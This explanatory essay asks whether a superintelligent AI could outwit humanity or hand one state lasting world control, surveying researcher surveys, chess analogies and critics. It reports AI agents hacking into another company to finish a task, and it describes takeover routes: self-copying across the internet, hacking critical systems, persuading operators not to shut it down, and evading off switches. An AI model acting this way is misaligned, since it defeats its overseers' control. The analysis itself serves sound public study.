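# Could advanced AI outmanoeuvre humanity, or give one state lasting control of the world?

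## What is feared, and what do the terms mean?

Debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) includes two linked worries about power. The first is that an AI system with its own goals, and far better than people at strategy, could get its way by means that nobody foresees. The second is that a government could use such a system to gain lasting control over the rest of the world. Western writers usually have China in mind, although the reasoning applies to any state that builds the system early. What China wants is a separate question from what the technology would allow it to do.

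The two scenarios differ in who sets the AI's goals. In the first, usually called loss of control, an AI acts on goals that nobody with authority over it chose. In the second, state domination, the AI does what its government wants, and the danger comes from the government's aims. A government can use an AI to rule the world only if the AI follows its orders, and an AI that dependably follows orders will not take power for itself. Better methods of making AI obedient would therefore reduce the risk of loss of control but leave state domination as feasible as before, and perhaps more so.

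A state's attempt to gain lasting control of the world could end with an AI in control instead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) start from the standard description of world politics as anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. A state with a large enough lead in AI could replace anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. If the AI then escaped that state's control, the AI would take the top place. They argue that a race makes such a loss of control more likely, because a government in a hurry has reason to skimp on safety.

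Both worries depend on the premise that better strategy brings power over people who resist. The premise is not obvious, since clever people often fail to get their way. For it to hold, the AI's plans must be better than its opponents', and they must yield things that opponents cannot easily take back, such as money, computing power, weapons or the cooperation of officials. The opponents must also notice too late or have no good reply. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton holds a strong version of the premise. In remarks in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he predicts that AI will be able to cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", which would require neither robots nor an army. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. If the sceptics are right, both worries weaken, whereas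 evidence that AI will stay obedient, or that no government seeks world rule, would weaken only one of them.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. A single system that could draft a contract, find the fault in a program and plan a laboratory experiment, each to a professional's standard, might qualify. Writers set the bar at different heights, which partly explains why they disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Rendall and colleagues require AGI to match the most competent humans. The news site Cybernews set a lower bar, the level of a well-trained person, when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

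Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain, including strategy. A chess program that easily beats grandmasters does not qualify, because it outperforms humans only at chess. A superintelligence would have a comparable lead in law, biology, diplomacy and military planning.

Strategic capability is skill at reaching goals against opposition, by planning, persuading, bargaining, deceiving and adapting. Proving a theorem takes intelligence but little of this skill, because there is no opponent. A negotiator uses most of these abilities when working out what a supplier fears, hinting at a rival offer and changing course after the supplier calls the bluff.

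Manipulation is steering people or institutions in ways they do not notice or would reject if they understood them. Honest persuasion, by contrast, still works when the audience knows what the speaker is doing. UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy—without anyone noticing* (January 2026) describes a possible case in which one operator runs thousands of AI personas that pass for local people, tests which messages sway readers, and fakes a grassroots consensus. Swarms on that scale were still theoretical at the time.

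A misaligned AI pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. In the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into another AI company to solve a problem people had set them, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is far from an AI trying to rule, but it shows how a system pursuing a human goal can act in dangerous ways that its owners never intended.

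An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Rendall and colleagues describe several loops that could feed it. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, and help factories make more of them, and each gain would help to produce the next. Suppose an AI needs 12 months to build its successor, the successor needs 6 months to build the next generation, and each later interval is half the one before. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24 months, so a long run of generations fits into two years. If the first interval is T and each interval is r times the previous one, the total is T/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. If improvements become harder to find as fast as the AI gets better at finding them, r is 1 and progress stays steady. Much of the dispute is about the size of r and how soon physical limits would end the series. William MacAskill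 and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI developers keep scaling up. Rendall and colleagues list the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* among what may be the strongest replies from the other side.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without using it. The United States did not take over the world when it alone had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, though historians can argue about whether it could have. A state would have a decisive strategic advantage if its AI let it disarm every rival at once with little harm to itself.

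Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, that has become very hard for anyone to reverse. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) applies the word to authoritarian governments that use mass surveillance and censorship to make opposition harder to organise, which protects their rule. Its example is China's monitoring of dissidents and its repression of the Uyghurs. AI matters here chiefly because, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out, it sharply cuts the money and labour needed to watch a whole population. The paper also notes that states watched their citizens long before AI, and that governments outside the traditional autocracies can adopt the same methods. A group can achieve lock-in within one country without a decisive strategic advantage over others. Whoever gains such an advantage may still not achieve lock-in, because they may lose their lead to spies, imitators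 or their own mistakes.

### From Good to the US–China race

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought this machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that already reflects the worry about loss of control.

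At a symposium in March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. "Vingean unpredictability", named after him, is the inability to predict the particular moves of a more skilled agent, even when one can predict that it will succeed. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, presents Vinge's forecast alongside a milder one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expects AI to speed up research, including research on AI.

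Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned these speculations into a systematic argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that a very capable system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals give it reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off. He listed strategizing and social manipulation among the abilities that could help an AI gain power. He also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" and applied it to human projects as well as to machines, so both worries draw on his book.

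The emphasis on states grew from 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay urging democracies to reach superintelligence before China. By November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues trace how talk of a race then spread, up to President Trump's 2026 declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

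In September 2026, warnings from people who build AI systems brought loss of control back into the news. The warnings were based on their judgement rather than on measurements. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that his former employers were racing to create superhuman systems they could not fully control. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) also cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

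### Where AI stands in late 2026

Companies now use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to compare insurance plans, approach suppliers and negotiate contracts. The Los Angeles Times describes the agents as reliable enough for office work, though prone to errors, and reports that AI has answered mathematical questions open for decades. OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. Within a week, Klainerman records, a headline in *Le Monde* carried the complaint that the company had "annihilated my field of research". Coding agents have also taken on a crucial part of the engineering of new AI, which Rendall and colleagues regard as arguably an early stage of the loop that Good described. An academic researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it has become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers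 are confident will stay beyond AI's reach for long. But only 5.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll believed that superintelligence exists, and, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6% thought it would take a technological breakthrough.

### How many researchers share each worry

The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its newest survey, published in September 2026, uses answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. Asked about the next thirty years, 77% considered the large-scale manipulation of public opinion a substantial or extreme concern. Between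 69% and 72% said the same about authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

The previous wave, from 2023, had similar results. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) found that 79% of the 1,345 people who answered those questions were concerned about manipulation of public opinion, and 73% about authoritarian rulers. They warn that "concern" is ambiguous, since a respondent may think a scenario likely, disastrous, or both.

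None of these items matches either worry exactly. People can use AI to manipulate public opinion, so the 77% are not all afraid of AI scheming on its own. The item on badly set goals is closer to loss of control, and far fewer researchers worried about it. The item on authoritarian rulers concerns control over a ruler's own population, and someone may fear that greatly but still find world conquest absurd. The survey does suggest that more researchers worry about repressive governments using AI than about AI with the wrong goals.

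AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio reports several reasons for caution. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts drew on, and the answers were more than 18 months old at publication. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap.

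In another survey, researchers named in their own words the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% chose a threat to human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something nearer. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts rated shorter-term dangers. Even with practical countermeasures in place, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for each of two risks, dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power. Their threshold for catastrophe was harm on the order of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which falls far short of anyone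 ruling the world.

The Cybernews poll shows a similar pattern to the AI Impacts items. Malicious use by people was named as the main danger of the next ten years by 37.9% of respondents, while 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power and the weakening of institutions. Alliancy reports that both groups outnumbered those who chose misaligned AI. With 103 respondents, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 37.9% figure.

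## Why might a smarter agent's plans be unforeseeable?

Vingean unpredictability is the idea that people cannot foresee a smarter agent's moves but can still foresee its success, which seems contradictory. Writers usually explain it with chess, where everyone knows the rules and can check the result.

### Knowing the result without the moves

Vinge ran into the problem when he submitted a story about an intelligence greater than a human's. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius, but has to think of the genius's plan before describing it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

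If a spectator could predict which move Deep Blue would make in any position, she could make the same moves in her own games and play as well as Deep Blue. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must fail to predict at least some of its moves. That includes its programmers, who gave up the ability to predict its every move when they built a program that played better than they did. But they still knew how it chose between moves, so they knew it would try to win.

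In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this reasoning into a proof by contradiction. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. He assumes, for the sake of the proof, that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the assumption must be false.

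The proof rules out predicting every decision perfectly, but it allows forecasts that are right nine times out of ten, and Yampolskiy himself notes that statistical prediction can still beat chance. Even a beginner will sometimes guess a champion's move, such as when the champion has only one way out of check. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that someone could in theory predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its calculations with pen and paper. But that person would be running the program by hand and would not finish in time for the answer to be useful. The argument works best as a claim about forecasters who think more slowly or less well than the agent and have to answer before it acts.

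Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* how the outcome of an intelligent agent's actions can be predictable even when the actions are not. In one example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict the next turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, because his friend wants to get him there and knows the way. He also imagines a match between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only his prediction of how the game will end.

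The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on that forecast. If one player's rating is higher than the other's by some gap, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players have a gap of 0, which gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The rating gap is the only input. The formula contains no openings, positions or styles of play, so it yields a confident forecast of the result and no forecast at all of the moves.

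Elo ratings come from past games, though, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so there is no rating gap to put into the formula. Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* made a related point. One compared Kasparov to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say when it will switch the heating on. Both act to produce a particular result, so an observer can know the result without knowing the actions. But the observer needs grounds for believing that the system can produce that result. For a thermostat the grounds are an understanding of the mechanism, and for Kasparov they are his record against other masters. We have neither for a superintelligence, so forecasts have to rely on more general arguments about what intelligence can do.

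### Options that observers cannot list

A forecaster may know all of an opponent's options but not which one the opponent will choose, or the opponent may have options the forecaster has never thought of. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) is about the second kind of uncertainty. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if its observers cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. The concept always applies to a particular domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice knows that it will not knock the board over.

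Greater intelligence gives no advantage in noughts and crosses against anyone who has learned the basic strategy, because that person can always force a draw. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. Vingean unpredictability doesn't apply here because people already know the best play. Yudkowsky cautions, however, that the computer playing the game is part of a much more complicated world. If it could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, the number of squares would no longer limit its options.

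Markets, biology and politics are rich domains by comparison. There are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible proteins that are 100 amino acids long, far more than anyone could test. Traders react to one another's strategies, so a method that works this year may fail once others copy it. A politician can choose whom to approach, what to promise and what to conceal, in more combinations than anyone could list. According to AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, part of an introductory series on AI safety, superior intelligence matters only where the space of strategies is large and complex enough to contain surprisingly effective ones.

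Skill helps in a rich domain only if the domain also has patterns that a better mind can find and use. A lottery with a hundred million tickets offers plenty of choices, but a genius is no more likely than anyone else to pick the winner. Protein design clearly has such patterns. It is much less certain how far politics has them, because so much there depends on accident and on information that nobody has collected.

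Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which observers would not recognise a winning plan even if they saw it in advance. His example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the eleventh century. This person would understand cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces, but would not understand the sketch, because they would lack the facts that explain why the machine works.

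Whether people today are in a similar position depends on how much they already know about the domain. Arbital's contributors, quoted by Yampolskiy, argue that human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and that past discoveries of ways to exploit it were often surprising, so more surprises are likely. They add that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although people in both had the same kind of brain. But they also argue that scientists understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. An AI's most surprising plans would therefore probably come from fields that humans know little about.

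### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, apply this reasoning to humanity's future in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A page in the book's online supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, begins with the chess program Stockfish, which is easy to predict will win even though its moves are hard to predict. They extend this pattern to AIs that steer events in the real world, arguing that the smarter such an AI is, the harder it becomes to predict exactly what it will do, but the easier it becomes to predict that it will achieve its goals.

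For the chess example to carry over to a contest with humanity, four premises have to hold:

1. The contest takes place in a rich domain, with far more strategies than people can list.
2. The AI is much better than people at finding strategies that work in that domain.
3. The AI's goals conflict with human interests, or pursuing them would do people serious harm.
4. The AI has enough access to the world to carry out its plans, or can obtain it.

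If all four premises are true, people would probably lose to a plan they had not foreseen. But someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together a chance of only 0.8^4, or about 41%.

Few people dispute that the world is a rich domain. The size of the skill gap matters a lot too, and is much more contentious. AISafety.info suggests that a weak AI might obey humans and one about as capable as humans might make deals with them, while only a sufficiently capable one would try to take over. It compares such an AI to humans, who have power over chimpanzees despite being physically weaker. But an unarmed person alone in a forest has little power over chimpanzees. Humans dominate other apes with tools and organisation that they built up over thousands of years, and an AI would have to take these over or build its own.

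Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, whereas an AI in conflict with humanity would start without an army, a police force or legal authority. A grandmaster can beat a beginner after giving up a queen, but would have no chance with only a king and two pawns. The AI would likewise need a large enough advantage in skill to make up for its poor starting position, and chess ratings don't measure how large that advantage must be.

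An AI that needed land, energy or materials could harm people without being hostile to them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who bears ants no malice but floods their anthill to build a hydroelectric plant. Whether an AI would have harmful goals is an open question. Rendall and colleagues also cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence on AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes, which found no basis for extreme confidence either that the existential risk is large or that there is none. In the airport example, the passenger can't predict the route, just as a chess player can't predict Stockfish's next move, but he still arrives safely because the driver is trying to get him there.

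A common objection to the access premise is that an AI is stuck inside a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in their chapter "We'd Lose", according to the contents listed in *Resources for Chapter 6*. Rendall and colleagues write that an AI could spread copies of itself over the internet, hack into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade its operators not to switch it off. They quote the philosopher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending its source code to foreign governments with a promise of world domination. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company in 2026 showed that AI systems can reach computers their owners never meant them to touch. But getting into a company's network falls far short of keeping control of factories or weapons while governments try to take them back.

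Reviewers of the book mostly criticised the gaps between its premises and its conclusion. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who agrees with about half of the book counts three explicit premises and two equally important ones that Yudkowsky and Soares leave implicit. She thinks the book proves less than it claims. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis unproven and lists questions the book does not settle. These include how hard it is to align AI with human aims, which bears on the premise about goals, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed, which depends on skill and access. The reviewer also asks what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI, since people could use that time to prepare.

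### Does unpredictability imply defeat?

Surprising moves alone are not evidence of skill, because a player who picks moves at random is also hard to predict. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that an opponent can still be fairly sure of beating such a player, and grows surer with each bizarre move.

Arbital explains the difference with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down how likely each legal move seems. With 20 legal moves and no idea which is best, that might be 5% for each. RandomBlue then draws its move at random, using the observer's probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about the next move for either opponent, but very different expectations about who will win. A move the observer thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue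 plays it, the move is probably good for a reason the observer missed.

RandomBlue can constantly surprise its observer without any intelligence, which is a problem for Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is roughly proportional to the gap in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. Yudkowsky argues that real AI systems may also behave unpredictably while being less competent than people overall, because they search parts of a problem that people rarely look at. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. An odd action by a current AI system shows superior strategy only if it also tends to work.

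A large advantage in skill does not guarantee that the stronger player sees everything the weaker one can. In the discussion under *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, one participant mentions composed chess problems hundreds of moves deep that people can solve because every move is forced, while programs get lost searching the side branches. Such gaps would rarely help a human win or draw an ordinary game.

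A person may also recognise a plan they could never have invented. A beginner who could not have found a checkmate in three moves can follow it once someone plays it out. In a real conflict, recognition helps only if it comes in time to respond, and the air conditioner example is about plans that people would not recognise even while watching them unfold. The importance of that example depends on how common such plans are. Many schemes that nobody would have thought of still have ordinary parts that people can watch for, such as a large payment, a delivery of chemicals or a new account with administrator rights.

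Some defences work even if nobody can predict the plan. A bank that requires two signatures on large transfers stops every scheme that relies on a single corrupt clerk, including schemes the bank has never imagined. The defender has to know what needs protecting and find a rule that covers many lines of attack. But a clever opponent looks for a way around such a rule, perhaps by deceiving both signatories. Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence to look for a way around its off switch. Blocking its plans is most promising early, while the AI has few resources and people still control its computers.

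### Predicting aims

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Developers of current AI systems are less sure what goals their systems have. Training rewards an AI for what it does, and as Rendall and colleagues observe, many different goals could produce the same rewarded behaviour. Under Vingean unpredictability, people can't foresee a smarter agent's moves but can expect it to achieve its goal. That expectation is of little use if they don't know what the goal is.

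Bostrom argues that most final goals give an agent reason to acquire resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Arbital illustrates it with a large alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. An engineer who found superconducting cables in it could infer that the machine was built to move electricity efficiently and that its makers were intelligent. Similarly, observers might predict that an AI would seek energy and computing power without knowing its final goal.

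Bostrom went further in a comment on Vinge's work that Yampolskiy reproduces. He doubted that superintelligence would make the future unpredictable, and expected it to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. He also suggested looking at the values of the people who build the first superintelligence, since it would have the power to reshape the world to fit them. This assumes that the builders succeed in passing on their values, which people worried about loss of control doubt. His forecasts about resources and competition don't depend on that assumption and could help people decide what to guard, though they don't show how an attack would come.

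The same uncertainty about steps and goals affects attempts to make AI safe. Yampolskiy concludes that because AI is unpredictable, it can never be completely safe, though people can still make it safer. His proof does not rule out complete safety, because it concerns only a system's individual actions. People routinely rely on experts whose individual actions they cannot predict, as long as they have good reason to trust the experts' aims and competence. Such reasons are hard to get for an AI whose goals developers cannot infer from its behaviour.

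### Fearon's objection

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that debates about superintelligence have a clear subject. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. He considers "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition, and thinks it more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do or would struggle to do.

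Fearon calls the alternative "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. If a defender disconnects a weapons-control network from the outside world, someone supposes that the AI brainwashes the network's operators. If people can credit the AI with any power that physics allows, the list of possible threats is endless and no defence is adequate. Fearon argues that the only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

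Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have imagined viruses, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. In their view, people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

The virus example shows that being unable to imagine a danger is no reason to rule it out. But it does not show that any particular unimagined danger is likely, and anyone who looks only at the cases that turned out to be real will overestimate how common they are. People can also sometimes act against a threat they do not understand, as port cities did when they quarantined ships centuries before anyone had seen a virus. The gorilla comparison assumes that the AI would be as much smarter than humans as humans are than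 gorillas, but the size of that gap is disputed.

Fearon also claims less than the reply suggests. He seems to Rendall and colleagues to use the problem of definition to discount the threat, but he writes that he has no considered view on the danger from artificial entities with their own agency. He objects to basing national policy on capabilities that have no stated limits. Someone could accept this objection and still think loss of control likely, provided they could say which capabilities the AI would need and why people would fail to stop it.

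## What limits a superior mind in the real world?

Several writers think real-world conditions would hold a superintelligence back much more than people who fear it suppose. Strategists in the real world work from partial information, events overtake their plans, and they need other people's money, labour or obedience to get anything done. A chess player, by contrast, can see the whole board, and the position changes only when somebody moves.

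### Chaos

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Chaos theory explains why no real intellect could do this. In a chaotic system, small errors in what a forecaster knows about the present grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when that error reaches Δ, the largest the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

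T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurement adds little time to a forecast, because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of accuracy. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, where λ is the rate at which errors grow, however long the horizon was to begin with. Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1°C and can tolerate 3°C has a horizon of about 10 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend it to about 30 days, and another thousandfold improvement to about 50. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Quantum uncertainty also sets a minimum initial error that no instrument can reduce.

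Forecasters can sometimes predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they cannot predict its course. They cannot tell whether it will rain in London on a particular day next June, but they can estimate the odds from climate records. However, some chaotic systems switch unpredictably between patterns of behaviour, and the odds change when they do.

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically under some conditions, but nobody knows how much chaos affects what a whole brain does. If it affects people's decisions, even a superintelligence could not always predict how someone would react to a message, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder. Cruder manipulation could still work, as it does for swindlers, who cannot predict how any one person will reply, so they write to thousands and pursue those who answer.

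An agent that can act does not have to forecast far ahead. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can keep it in parts of the table where her flippers can reach it and respond to each bounce. In the temperature example, someone who measures the temperature every day needs only a one-day forecast, in which an error of 0.1°C grows to just 0.14°C. Chaos may even help an agent that understands the system well, since a small push at the right moment can have a large effect.

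An agent that steers by feedback must keep watching and acting, though, and if it loses contact, the system soon drifts off course. Other agents are steering too, and a central bank or an army that reacts quickly may be able to cancel an AI's small pushes without being nearly as clever. A plot that needs hundreds of corrections also gives people hundreds of chances to notice it. Chaos is a good argument against plans that unfold over years exactly as the AI calculated at the start, but a weak one against an AI that takes opportunities as they arise.

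### Missing data and unwinnable positions

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel supposes that someone builds an AI a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem they work on. He still would not worry about it, because he thinks many problems have no clever shortcut. He compares the AI's position to the Kobayashi Maru, a training exercise in *Star Trek* that no cadet can win.

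Sometimes a superior mind lacks the facts it needs. If the evidence fits three suspects equally well, no detective can deduce which one is guilty. Hoel argues that people wrongly attribute magical powers to superintelligence, such as curing cancer without doing any experiments.

Experiments also take time, and faster thinking cannot always shorten them. Suppose researchers take ten years to develop a new drug, spending four years thinking and six waiting to see how patients respond. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need the six years of waiting. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a possible future in which AI brings a brief golden age of science, but progress is very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck. She gives medicine as an example of a field where it was not.

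Better thinking can still make some experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, often gives in minutes an answer that might take months in a laboratory. But it could do this only because it had learned from some 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

Hoel also argues that a bad starting position can outweigh superior skill, and not only in chess. He thinks great human players would probably beat a superintelligence consistently at StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, if the AI had to start 30 seconds late. The AI may think a hundred times faster than they do, but the game runs at the same speed for both sides. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to subdue every nation, starting with one unit on a map that humanity's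 bases already cover.

These are thought experiments, and the last one depends on the AI starting alone. One reader replied that people might hand over control because the temptation to leave decisions to a better decision-maker would become irresistible. Another pointed out that Hoel claims only that nobody can "consistently" conquer the world, so a strategy that usually fails could still succeed once. That reader cited Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great as people who had been in a position to do it, though both began with vast resources. Hoel's objection is much weaker against the fear of state domination, because a government that owned a superintelligence would begin with an army, an industrial base and a population.

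### Planning for the long term

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking. They doubt it would have much advantage in strategies that take years to play out. They call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Running a company for a decade is long-term, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

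They expect less from intelligence in the second kind of work because of a pattern in forecasting. Sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin over short periods, but the margin shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb.

Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test. Doctors averaged 7.4, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2, although those chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But chief executives' scores rose with the size of the firm, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 in firms with 25 to 249 and 6.7 in the largest, which is some evidence that quick processing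 does help. Data on people also cannot show what a mind far outside the human range would do.

Even an AI that was better at long-term strategy would be competing with humans who had AI help of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one staffed entirely by AI and the other led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They argue that people would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were so much more useful than AIs with short-term goals that anyone without them fell badly behind. They think this is unlikely, because AIs with short-term goals could supply most of AI's value and help people write software that hackers cannot break into.

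They also argued in 2022 that it is hard to train AI systems to pursue long-term goals. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk at each step, a system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers have since built agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, so the obstacle was less severe than it looked, though those tasks are still much shorter than a strategy lasting years.

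A commenter on the essay objected that an AI would need to find only one plan beyond human comprehension that gave it a large advantage, so showing that such plans usually fail is not enough. Chess also gives some reason to doubt that the firm with a human in charge could compete. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that teams of a human and a program once consistently beat programs playing alone, but that major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended after AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Their argument also assumes that both sides have AI tools of similar quality. It would offer little reassurance to a country whose rival had far better tools, even if all of the rival's systems had short-term goals.

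### Intelligence and power

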